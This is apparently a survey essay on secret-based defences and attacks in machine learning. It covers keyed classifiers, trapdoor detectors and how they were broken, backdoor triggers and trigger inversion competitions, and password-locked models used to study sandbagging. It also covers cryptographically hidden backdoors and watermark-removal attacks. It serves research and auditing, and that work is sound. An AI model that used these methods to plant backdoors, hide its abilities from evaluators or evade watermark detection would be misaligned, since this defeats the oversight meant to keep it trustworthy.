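The attacker in these tests knows the public model and the training data but not the key or the retrained weights. One attack used the public model as the surrogate and could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. All the keyed classifiers kept nearly 79 percent accuracy. In the other attack, the attacker picked a random key, retrained the public model with it, and used the result as the surrogate. The fully retrained classifiers kept about 80 percent accuracy, but those retrained with LoRA fell to 52 percent for blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, 8 percent for 8 by 8, and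 0.73 percent for 16 by 16.

The largest blocks allow by far the most keys but gave the least protection. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that the additional LoRA weights did not fully capture the shuffling. If so, classifiers with different keys would remain very similar internally, and an attacker could do almost as well with a wrong key as with the right one. The surrogate in this attack is what another customer's phone would contain. A picture altered to fool one phone's LoRA classifier would therefore probably fool nearly all the others, which the separate keys were meant to prevent.

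MaungMaung and colleagues cite Rusu and colleagues but did not include PBA among their attacks, because it needs the retrained weights and their threat model assumes the attacker doesn't have them. That assumption is harder to defend for a phone than for a server, since the attacker may own the phone. Someone who extracts the weights from a device may also find the key there, and would then not need a substitute key to attack that device.

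### Traps with a secret signature

Other defenders let attackers find adversarial examples and tried to recognise them afterwards. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) planted artificial weaknesses, called trapdoors, in a classifier. They compared their method to a honeypot, a decoy that security staff set up to attract intruders. An attacker who follows the gradient should run into a trapdoor before finding a natural weakness.

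To protect the label "stop sign", for example, the defender picks a faint pattern, such as a 6 by 6 square of random noise mixed into a corner of the picture at 10 percent strength. The defender adds it to many training pictures of other things, labels them all "stop sign", and trains the classifier on them along with the normal pictures. The classifier learns to report a stop sign whenever the pattern is present. Attackers use the same technique to plant hidden triggers in models.

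The secret is a signature of what happens inside the network when the pattern appears. Let g(x) be the list of activations, the numbers that a late layer of the network produces for picture x, and let Δ be the pattern. The signature is the average

S = E[ g(x + Δ) ]

over many pictures x. For every new picture, a detector measures how closely the activations point in the same direction as S:

similarity = g(x) · S / (|g(x)| |S|)

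This cosine similarity is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. The detector rejects any picture whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Shan and colleagues usually set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly reject 5 percent of normal pictures.

The trapdoor defence was tested against six standard attacks on four classifiers, for digits, traffic signs, small photographs and faces. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94 percent of adversarial examples in every combination of attack and classifier. The face classifier needed 1,283 trapdoors. The protected classifiers were at most about one percentage point less accurate on normal pictures than the originals.

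Shan and colleagues assumed that an attacker has the classifier's weights but not the detector or the training data. They also tested attackers who know more, including one who knew the exact trapdoor and retrained the classifier to forget it. Adversarial examples made on the cleaned classifier no longer resembled the signature, but they fooled the protected classifier at most 6.7 percent of the time. Even examples made on the original classifier, which had no trapdoor, succeeded no more than 3 percent of the time. Adding the trapdoors had changed the classifier so much that attacks on the clean version rarely transferred.

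### Reading the signature off the trap

Carlini (2020) attacked the protected classifier directly in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*. He first assumed that the attacker knows the signature. The attacker then needs a picture that the classifier gets wrong and whose activations do not resemble the signature. Carlini combined the two aims in one score, the classification loss minus eight times the similarity, and followed its gradient.

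Carlini measured the result by the detector's AUC, the probability that a random adversarial example looks more suspicious to the detector than a random normal picture. AUC is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. Shan and colleagues had reported at least 0.97 for standard attacks. They had also tried the same combined score, and the lowest AUC they reported for an adaptive attack was 0.76, with pictures altered 6.3 times as much. Carlini's version reduced the AUC to 0.46 while keeping the alterations within the original limit. He could not explain why their attempt had failed.

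With a combined score, the attacker may use too much of the permitted change on one aim and too little on the other, so Carlini alternated between them. When the classifier already mislabels the picture, the attacker takes a step that reduces the picture's similarity to the signature. When the label is still correct, the attacker takes a step towards a wrong one, after removing the part of that step that would increase the similarity. If the best step towards a wrong label were two units right and one unit up, and moving right increased the similarity, the attacker would move only up.

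This reduced the AUC to 0.02, meaning that adversarial examples nearly always looked less suspicious to the detector than normal pictures. With a threshold that rejected 10 percent of normal pictures, the detector caught no adversarial examples. The attack took Carlini two and a half hours from first opening the code, and he published a recording of his screen.

The attacker does not need to be told the signature. Shan and colleagues designed the trap so that ordinary adversarial examples would produce activations close to it. An attacker can therefore make many ordinary adversarial examples, record their activations, and take the average:

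S̃ = E[ g(A(x)) ]

where A(x) is an ordinary adversarial example made from picture x. The attacker then runs the same attack with S̃ in place of S. The estimate is an approximate equivalent of the secret, and it becomes more accurate the more reliably the trap attracts attackers. Carlini states that this also breaks the defence, but gives no separate AUC for it.

Shan and colleagues had planned to replace the trapdoor and the detector if the secret leaked, but an attacker who obtains the new classifier can repeat the averaging.

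Carlini also gave a more general argument. Suppose an attacker can turn each picture into two adversarial examples with perpendicular activations, and submits one at random. A signature that points almost the same way as one example's activations must point well away from the other's, so the detector will miss at least half of the attacks.

### The amended defence

Carlini contacted Shan and colleagues before their paper went to press, and they worked with him to test both attacks and look for a fix. On digits, the attack that used the known signature succeeded nearly 90 percent of the time, even with the detector running. Shan and colleagues concluded that both attacks, including the one that estimates the signature, effectively broke the basic design.

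In the amended version by Shan and colleagues, the detector compares only a random 5 percent of the activations, and the defender can change the signature at any time by selecting a different 5 percent, with almost no overhead. Earlier tests had shown that a moderately large random sample was enough to recognise the standard attacks. They also planted several trapdoors for each label, and assumed that the attacker knows how many.

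Random selection cut the success rate of the attack that used the known signature to about 40 percent. Extra trapdoors made little difference to an attacker who knows all of them. An attacker who has to estimate the signatures must first sort the adversarial examples into groups, one for each trapdoor, and makes errors in the sorting. With both random selection and extra trapdoors, this second attack succeeded less than 40 percent of the time. Shan and colleagues noted that an attacker could probably improve the estimates with more effort, and called the results preliminary.

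Carlini did not analyse the amended version and called its strength an open question. The random selection of activations resembles the random resizing that Athalye and colleagues defeated in 2018 by averaging over many draws. An attacker could likewise try to reduce the similarity for many random selections at once.

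## 2019 to 2026: hidden triggers and passwords in trained models

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in a text. The trapdoors of Shan and colleagues were backdoors planted by a defender, but more often an attacker plants them. An attacker can use the same method as Shan and colleagues, training the model on mislabelled examples that contain the trigger. The model still passes ordinary tests because the test inputs do not contain the trigger.

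When a model has a hidden trigger or password, the attacker has the secret and an auditor is trying to find it. Inputs that work like the trigger now help the auditor, who can use any of them to show that the model misbehaves. They are less useful for finding out what the attacker planted.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

Trigger inversion is the search for an input pattern that sets off a hidden behaviour. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, does this for image classifiers, one label at a time. For each label t, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to almost any picture:

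minimise over m and Δ: E[ L( f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), t ) ] + λ|m|

Here f is the classifier, x is a clean picture, and the loss L is low when f gives the label t. Δ is a pattern the same size as the picture, and the mask m sets how much of the pattern shows at each pixel, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). |m| is the sum of the mask's values, so a larger λ favours smaller patches. The auditor follows the gradient, as attackers do when making adversarial examples, but looks for a single patch that works on many pictures.

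A large enough patch can make a model give any picture any label. For example, if a photograph of a cat covers the whole picture, the model will label it "cat". A planted trigger usually needs far fewer pixels. If nine labels need patches of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth probably has a backdoor.

The smallest pattern that works may not be the one the attacker planted. Suppose the trigger is nine white pixels, and the model learns to change its answer whenever at least six of them are white. Then 130 combinations of these pixels work. A search for the smallest working pattern returns one of the 84 combinations with six pixels rather than the attacker's nine.

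*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, describes a competition that tested whether people could recognise recovered triggers. The organisers planted triggers in an image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify each recovered pattern from a list of eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5 percent of the time. The second-best entry used an image generator to make its patterns look more natural. From these patterns, 92 percent of people recognised a clownfish and 88 percent a sandwich, but only 17 percent recognised a strawberry and 3 percent an apple. For triggers that changed the texture of the whole picture, the figures ranged from 5 to 27 percent.

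### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

Triggers in language models are harder to search for, because almost any text could be one. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, scored entrants separately on finding text that worked and on finding the text the organisers had planted. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 188 participants for the smaller of two models and 121 for the larger.

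The models had 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), each contained 1,000 triggers, ten per target string. One trigger, "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap", made the model produce a Linux command that weakens a computer's login restrictions. Participants received all 100 target strings and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 strings, and could submit 20 guesses per string. They also had the model's weights from before and after the triggers were planted.

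The first score, recall, measured how closely the guesses resembled the true triggers. For a target string with a set Y of true triggers and a set X of guesses, it was

recall = (1/|Y|) · Σ over y in Y of [ max over x in X of BLEU(x, y) ]

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, compares two texts by the words and short phrases they share, and runs from 0 to 1. For the first score, the organisers used it to compare each true trigger with the closest guess. For the second, the reverse-engineered attack success rate, they gave each guess to the model and used BLEU to compare the output with the target string. This second score is close to 1 if the guesses work, whether or not they resemble the true triggers. The organisers ranked entries by the average of the two scores.

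Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, compares the results on the smaller model with a random baseline:

| Method | Recall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | 0.14 | – |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

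Random sentences in the style of the known triggers have a recall of about 0.14 because they share a few short phrases with the true triggers by chance. Maloyan and colleagues put this baseline at 0.14 to 0.17, so even the winner's recall may be no better than chance.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, describe the entry that won on the smaller model and came second on the larger one. Rounding errors reduced its success rate from 100 percent on the team's own computers to 97 and 98 percent on the two final leaderboards. No entrant's recall exceeded 17 percent. Anshuman Suri, who came ninth of 26 on the smaller model and seventh of 16 on the larger, also reports a success rate close to 100 percent in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, but his efforts to improve recall raised it only from about 13 to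 16 percent.

### Why the search missed the planted triggers

The leading entries used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It starts from an initial text and uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens (words or pieces of words) would make the target string more likely. It tries a random selection of these replacements, keeps the best one, and repeats. GCG scores a text only by how likely it makes the target, so the search stops at any text that produces the target, whether or not that text is a planted trigger.

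The winning team improved how GCG scores candidate texts. A model that always picks its most likely next token won't produce the target if even one of the target's tokens is not the top choice, so the team focused the score on the least likely token in the target instead of weighting all tokens equally. They also cut the average time to find a working text from 120 to 17 seconds by tuning the method's settings.

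Straznickas and colleagues started their search at the planted triggers to see why it had missed them. If a planted trigger were more effective than any nearby text, the search would stay there. On the final version of the smaller model, it stayed at only about 33 percent of the triggers they had been given. For the other two thirds, changing a token in the trigger made the target string more likely. A search for the most effective text will therefore usually move away from the planted trigger, even if it starts there. The triggers where the search stayed are also hard to find, because a search that starts elsewhere can reach some other working text first.

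The organisers had used adversarial training to make substitutes harder to find. This had some effect, since only 5.5 percent of triggers passed the same test on an earlier practice version of the model. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other scores that might favour the planted triggers, but none did.

The planted triggers helped participants find substitutes. When Straznickas and colleagues started a search from a trigger for an unrelated target string, the search often finished much faster, sometimes in one to three steps. Suri noticed that the model sometimes produced another planted string while he was searching for one target. Starting from known triggers raised his overall score from about 20 to 30 out of 100.

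Straznickas and colleagues point out that a real auditor may not have the list of harmful outputs, any known triggers or the original model. Under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors provably resist searches for the trigger altogether. But Straznickas and colleagues think it is probably much easier to tell that someone has corrupted a model than to recover the exact trigger.

### Where inversion worked in TrojAI

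TrojAI tested that easier task. Over several years, research teams submitted programs that had to tell clean models from models with backdoors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues list results for trigger inversion in 17 rounds, which covered images, text, network traffic and agents in simulated worlds. The best listed AUC was at least 0.86 in every round except one on network traffic, where it was 0.71.

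Several of the successful methods did not recover the planted trigger, or even look for it. PICCOLO, which scans text classifiers, looks for words likely to be part of a trigger and then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It reached an AUC of about 0.9 in tests that included 3,839 models. In the rounds with simulated agents, the listed method examined how an agent's decisions depended on what it observed, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not explicitly invert triggers.

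BAIT, which won the rounds on large language models, searches for the planted output instead. It adds each token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to the end of many ordinary prompts and follows the continuations that are most likely on average across those prompts. With most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. But if the token is the first one of a planted sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence whatever the prompt was. BAIT flags the model if it finds a sentence that stays likely across the prompts. This is a bypass, since the auditor needs neither the trigger nor a substitute for it.

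BAIT's average AUC was 0.98 in a test on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for five methods that searched for a trigger and an output together. However, BAIT relies on the backdoor having a fixed output. Reese and colleagues also studied a model trained to answer condescendingly when the prompt contains the word "thick". That backdoor has no fixed sentence for BAIT to find.

### Where it failed

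Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and always the same. According to Reese and colleagues, it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same label, or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. It can also be slow. In one round on models that locate objects in pictures, existing methods averaged 50 hours per model, against a time limit of ten minutes. A newer method, ODSCAN, took a few hundred seconds because it quickly narrowed the search to the most promising objects and labels.

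Attackers can also make the search harder. Most backdoors still work if the trigger changes slightly, so a gradient search that gets close to the trigger can find a version that works. An attack called GRASP changes how the model behaves near the trigger, which defeats such searches without weakening the backdoor.

Clean models can also have triggers, even though nobody planted them. For example, a classifier that uses stripes to tell zebras from horses will call a horse a zebra if someone adds a striped patch. In nine of TrojAI's first twelve rounds, at least half of the teams wrongly flagged between 4 and 14 percent of the clean models. Reese and colleagues suspected that natural weaknesses of this kind caused the errors but did not confirm it.

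A tool called Ex-Ray tries to tell natural triggers from planted ones. It finds a small group of neurons that distinguishes ordinary horses from ordinary zebras, and another that distinguishes horses with the recovered patch from horses without it. If the two groups largely overlap, the patch is probably natural. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25 percent.

Weak backdoors, which work less reliably, can also be harder to detect. To qualify for the 2024 round on language models, a backdoor had to work more than 95 percent of the time, and the best programs from four teams detected these backdoors perfectly. When Reese and colleagues ran the four programs on a small set of models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. An attacker who can try a trigger many times may be content with a backdoor that works only occasionally. Weak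 backdoors made less difference in an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, where the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05.

### When a substitute is enough

To show that a model can be made to produce a particular harmful output, an auditor needs only a text that works. The leading entries in the 2023 challenge found one for almost every target string. A substitute can also help repair a model. Researchers used a method called DBS to recover triggers from text models, then used those triggers to remove the backdoors, which cut the success rate of the real triggers from 98.7 to 5.8 percent. Reese and colleagues caution that nobody can be certain a repaired model is completely clean.

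A substitute trigger does not prove that someone planted a backdoor, because clean models also have triggers. It also reveals little about who planted one. Suri suggests that investigators who knew the exact trigger could look for the web pages that had put it into the training data, then block those pages or take action against whoever was responsible. But a string that GCG assembled from unrelated tokens probably appears on no web page. Blocking the substitute would not protect a company's users either, because the attacker's own trigger would still work.

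Maloyan concludes from the low recall that trigger recovery is currently unsuitable for auditing models. This is right for an audit that has to identify the original trigger, but the same methods almost always established whether any input leads to a known harmful output, so the conclusion is too strong for audits that need only that.

### Passwords that hide an ability

A secret phrase in the prompt can also unlock a useful ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform a task well only when the prompt contained a password. They wanted to test how developers look for dangerous abilities before releasing a model. A developer who only asks a model to do something may underestimate what it can do, particularly if the model is sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability).

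The training data came in two parts. For each ordinary prompt x, the model learned to give the answer of a much weaker model. For the same kind of prompt with the password before and after it, the model learned to give a strong answer:

data = { (x, weak answer) } ∪ { (password + x + password, strong answer) }

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: programming, competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining errors in code. They then tried to restore the hidden ability without the password by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it doesn't matter how long or hard to guess the password is.

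For tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains much less information. The correct choice among four options gives at most two bits, whereas a full solution shows the model how to write every line.

Unlocking one subject usually unlocked others. Fine-tuning on one area of mathematics restored performance in all of them, and the effect carried over between mathematics and programming. This happened even when Greenblatt and colleagues had locked each area with a different password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Results on the multiple-choice questions varied by subject. Training on a subject that had never been locked did not help much.

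Poor demonstrations, written by the weaker model Llama-7B, were less effective. The locked models became better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their performance with the password, however many examples they received. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that this weakens safety evaluations like Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. On the code-explanation task, even good demonstrations left a large gap, probably because the locked model could not imitate them well. Examples written by the strong model itself closed the gap, but a real auditor would not have those.

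An auditor without good demonstrations may still be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. In one version, they had the model answer 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. The training recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code explanation. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem.

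The method needs some correct answers as feedback. If a model is right one time in ten, 640 attempts give about 64 correct answers, enough to fill the next round of training. At one time in 10,000, they usually give none, and the next round then trains on wrong answers picked at random. As expected, the method failed completely on models that produced random text without the password.

Fine-tuning may have unlocked the models so well because fine-tuning had also created the locks, perhaps changing the models only superficially. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but still only a small number of demonstrations.

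A model that hides an ability for reasons other than a trained password might be harder to unlock. The password locks follow a simple rule, and the models had learned to attempt the task even when they gave weak answers, so reinforcement learning had something to build on. Greenblatt and colleagues also did nothing to protect the locks against fine-tuning. They note that a developer who wanted to deceive auditors might use training methods designed to make later fine-tuning fail.

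## 2020 to 2026: what has been proved about hidden components

Suppose an attacker can test guesses at a 128-bit key, and only the exact key works. If the system reports only whether a guess is right, the attacker may need 2^128 guesses. If it also reports how many bits are right, about 128 guesses are enough. The attacker starts with all zeros and changes one bit at a time, keeping each change that raises the count. For the key 1011, the guess 0000 has one correct bit and 1000 has two, so the first bit must be 1. The guess 1100 has only one, so the second bit must be 0.

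What an attacker can learn also depends on which questions it can ask. Suppose a system has a secret list of positions in a long string of bits. For any string, it reports whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd, but it is wrong for 10 percent of strings. An attacker who can choose the strings picks one at random, asks about it, flips one bit and asks again. If the two reports differ, the position of that bit is probably on the list. Both reports are correct at least 80 percent of the time, so repeating the test on a few dozen other random strings is enough to settle whether that position is on the list. An attacker who sees only reports on random strings faces a much harder problem, which cryptographers widely believe is infeasible to solve (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*).

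To prove that a hidden component is safe, a designer has to show that no realistic attacker can get useful feedback. Cryptographers can do this for digital signatures if certain calculations are hard. Researchers have since built signatures into classifiers, some to protect the classifiers and others to hide backdoors in them.

### Classifiers that check a signature

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether a classifier could have adversarial examples that nobody can find in a realistic amount of time. They started with any classification task and any classifier with adversarial examples, then changed the task so that every input x comes with a short digital signature on x. The new classifier rejects the input if the signature is invalid and otherwise labels x as before.

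An attacker who changes x to a misleading x′ must forge a valid signature on x′. Finding a second signature on the original x would not help, because the label would stay the same. Adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker with unlimited time could find them by trying every possible signature.

This version has a practical flaw, because the classifier needs a public key that does not appear in ordinary training data. Garg and colleagues gave every input its own pair of keys and attached the public one to the input. But an attacker could then substitute their own public key and sign x′ with the matching private key. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues stored the public key in an error-correcting code. For example, if the code repeats each bit 101 times and the classifier takes the majority, changing a single bit of the key takes at least 51 changes, so an attacker who may change only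 50 entries of the input cannot replace the key.

The classifier itself contains no secret, so its owner could publish all of it. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If attackers with limited time do worse against some classifier than attackers with unlimited time, and anyone can efficiently generate examples of the task, then hard computational problems must exist.

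However, Garg and colleagues designed the task so that the defence would work. Photographs do not come with signatures, and a self-driving car could use this defence only if someone signed what its camera saw. In a second construction, the classifier must give every input one of two labels and cannot reject any, but that task is also artificial. They left open whether computational hardness can protect ordinary image classifiers.

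### A backdoor that only its maker can use

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used signatures for the opposite purpose. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company wants to sell applicants a tiny change to their applications that guarantees approval, without the bank noticing.

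The company divides each application into a main part m and a few unimportant digits z, such as the last digits of the requested amount. It then adds a signature check to the honest classifier h:

h̃(m, z) = "approve" if z is a valid signature on m, and h(m, z) otherwise

To get an application approved, the company signs m with its private key and replaces z with the signature. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature by chance, so the altered classifier does as well as the unaltered one in any test the bank runs.

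A valid signature exists for every application, so a huge number of inputs would trigger the backdoor. But finding even one without the private key means forging a signature, which a good scheme makes infeasible even if the bank can read the whole program, including the signature check. Collecting applications that the company has already altered doesn't help either, because signatures on some messages do not help anyone sign a new one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this property non-replicability. The construction needs only one-way functions, as does the classifier of Garg and colleagues.

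Further training does not necessarily remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. Fine-tuning easily opened the password locks of Greenblatt and colleagues, but it would not remove a backdoor from such a network.

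The proof does not guarantee that the backdoor is invisible. A bank that recognised the signature check could delete it, as factories do with locks on chips. The proof also covers only the backdoor, so if the honest classifier already had adversarial examples, an applicant could look for one of those without the company's key.

A second construction is undetectable even to someone with all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network that multiplies the input by random weights, takes cosines of the results and adds them up with trained weights. The sign of the total decides the label. The malicious company chooses weights that look random but have a hidden pattern, so that adding a secret vector k to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of each cosine and so flips the label. Telling these weights from truly random ones would require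 solving lattice problems that designers of encryption assume to be hard.

Although this backdoor is invisible, it is easy to copy. The altered input is x + k, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to get k and then use it on any other input. The signature backdoor is hard to copy, but it is visible in the code. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a naturally trained model could be both invisible and impossible to copy.

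The invisible construction originally worked only for networks with a single layer of random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof depends on knowing how honest weights are distributed, which nobody knows for a pre-trained model. A later method covers arbitrary networks, but it relies on a form of program scrambling that is still impractical. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had also described a version for ReLU networks, in which the random weights vary more than they should in one secret direction. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends that version to modern image classifiers. In one classifier, the trigger caused ships to be labelled as trucks 93 percent of the time, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 94 to 91 percent. The same trigger worked on 33 percent of ships in a clean model.

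An invisible backdoor may also give its maker little advantage. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the 2022 paper did not examine whether someone without the key could find equally strong adversarial examples, and such a person can do better than the backdoor's maker. The 2026 paper offers a new construction in which the backdoor is provably far stronger.

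### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user might be able to remove a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. The researcher Or Zamir, who worked on the 2022 paper, compared this to handwashing, which removes germs without first finding them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues turned the idea into proofs, using a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To find 7 + 5 without asking for it directly, a user picks a random number, say 38, and asks for 7 + 38, which is 45, and 5 − 38, which is 67. The user then asks for 45 + 67 and gets 12. All three answers are correct about 61 percent of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum. Rigging the program's answer to 7 + 5 would make no difference,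 because the user almost never asks for that sum.

The same trick can work on a model that predicts a number, if the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe prediction for an input x\*, the user picks two points on a straight line through x\* so that each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on average will probably be right about both. If it predicts 13 at a distance of 5 from x\* and 16 at a distance of 10 in the same direction, the line through those values gives 10 at x\*, regardless of the model's own prediction there. The user repeats this and takes the median.

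This method needs no training data, and the number of questions does not depend on how many features the input has. Training a new linear model would need at least roughly as many examples as features. But extending a line magnifies errors. Under the basic guarantee, the error can grow by a factor of up to 20 times the number of features, or 2,000 for 100 features. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reduced this growth somewhat for tasks in which the noise in the true labels is harmless. They also extended the method to polynomials, where the user needs more points on each line and the errors grow faster.

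For some tasks with yes-or-no inputs, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve, the user can clean the entire model. Any sufficiently accurate model for such a task depends on the same short list of input combinations, even if an attacker built it. The user extracts this list by querying the model, then measures the importance of each combination on fresh data. The resulting model is practically independent of the attacker's choices.

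These methods require only that the suspicious model be accurate on average, which the user can check with a small sample, that the true answers follow a simple pattern, and that the inputs be evenly distributed. Some assumption about the true answers and inputs is unavoidable. If the true answers were completely random, asking the model about one input would reveal nothing about any other, and cleaning the model would take as much data as training a new one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues consider their results preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work for real models.

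The 2022 paper had suggested the simpler remedy of averaging the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. This works only if the copies differ from the input by more than the change that triggers the backdoor. An attacker who knows how much the copies differ can design the backdoor to use a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers everywhere near a chosen input.

### Erasing a watermark without the key

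A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the provider of an AI model puts into the model's output so that a detector with a secret key can recognise it. In one common design for text, the key and the preceding words select a "green" part of the vocabulary before each token, and the model slightly favours green tokens. If half of the vocabulary is green each time, 200 tokens of human writing will contain about 100 green ones, give or take 7, so a text of that length with 140 is almost certainly watermarked.

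Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that under certain assumptions an attacker can erase any watermark without having the key or knowing which scheme the provider used. They observed that the attacker doesn't need to preserve the meaning of the text; for example, a student who asked for an essay will be satisfied with any other essay that would get the same grade.

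The attacker needs a way to judge quality and a way to make small random changes, such as deleting a few words and having a weak model fill the gap. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the text is still at least as good as the original, and otherwise tries another. After enough steps, the text no longer depends on the original. A useful detector rarely flags text written without the key, so it will rarely flag this text either.

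The theorem has three conditions:

- For any fixed text, the probability that a randomly chosen key makes the detector flag it is at most p.
- Each random change keeps the quality at least as high with probability at least r.
- The changes can lead from any sufficiently good text to any other without going below the required quality, and the process does not get stuck in a regular cycle.

The attacker then succeeds with probability of about (1 − p)/2, or 45 percent if p is 10 percent. This takes on the order of t/r attempted changes, where t is the number of accepted changes needed before the result no longer depends on the starting text. The probability is halved because the third condition covers only texts of at least median quality. If the condition also holds for worse texts, the success rate approaches 1 − p, or 90 percent in this example. A detector that makes fewer false accusations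 is therefore easier to evade in this way.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three watermarks in 200-token texts by Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The attack reduced the average detection scores from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above chance to between 0.7 and 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.645. On average, GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals. The model that filled the gaps was much too weak to write the texts itself. When it was used to write them, GPT-4 rated the watermarked version much better in all 40 comparisons. A similar attack also removed two image watermarks.

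### Whether the assumptions hold

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) doubted that real attacks meet these conditions. To test whether a heavily altered text can still be traced to its original, they took two texts written for the same prompt, altered one up to 1,000 times and asked language models which of the two the result came from. Stronger models handled the cases that weaker ones missed, and together they identified the correct original in all 4,555 tests.

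They also compared automatic quality judges with people. The best judge scored 77 percent on a measure that combines missed and false alarms, so errors would accumulate over hundreds of changes. They also questioned whether small changes can always lead from one good text to another without passing through bad ones. For example, *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both good answers to a request for a story, but all mixtures of the two may be bad.

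The researchers' own attacks on three watermarks removed the mark in 26 percent of cases on average. Human reviewers found that about 60 percent of the texts they checked from these successful attacks had become worse, which lowered the success rate to about 10 percent.

These averages understate the danger because they include methods that hardly ever worked, such as replacing single words, whereas an attacker would pick the best method for each watermark. The best methods had success rates of 18, 23 and 49 percent after human review, although each figure depends on at most 20 reviewed texts. The experiment also shows that attackers need less than the theorem assumes, because some altered texts lost the watermark even though all of them still had recognisable traces of their origin. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better automatic judges could make the attacks work.

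*Disappearing Ink* (2025) raises another objection. It argues that the theorem does not apply to computer programs, because no general method can check whether any given program does what a prompt asks. This objection to the proof is correct, but it does not show that code watermarks are secure. The same paper breaks a common type of code watermark with obfuscation, which rewrites a program without changing what it does.

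Zhang and colleagues anticipated that some prompts, such as a request to solve a set of equations and present the answer in a fixed format, leave no room for random changes. But if a prompt has only one good answer, the provider has no room to add a watermark either.

### Attackers who make their own keys

An attacker who knows how a watermark works can skip the long series of random changes. In *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (2024), Diaa, Aremu and Lukas trained a small language model to rewrite watermarked text in one step. They assumed the attacker knows the watermarking method but has no key, no watermarked text from the provider and no access to the provider's detector.

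The attacker creates new keys and uses them to watermark text from a public model. A second public model then rewrites each text several times. Since the attacker has the keys, they can run the detector on every version. Versions that lost the watermark and are still good serve as positive examples, and the rest as negative ones. The attacker trains the rewriting model to prefer the positive examples, using many keys so that it learns changes that remove the watermark whatever the key is.

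The attacker gets all feedback from surrogate keys and a copy of the detector, and none from the provider's system. The trained rewriting models had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and they evaded all four watermarks in the main test more than 96 percent of the time, even on text from a model with 70 billion parameters. Diaa and colleagues report a negligible effect on quality. Training took less than seven hours on a graphics processor and cost at most $10. The models also worked on watermarks unseen in training. For image watermarks, *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks* (2023) had already found that a single surrogate key was enough.

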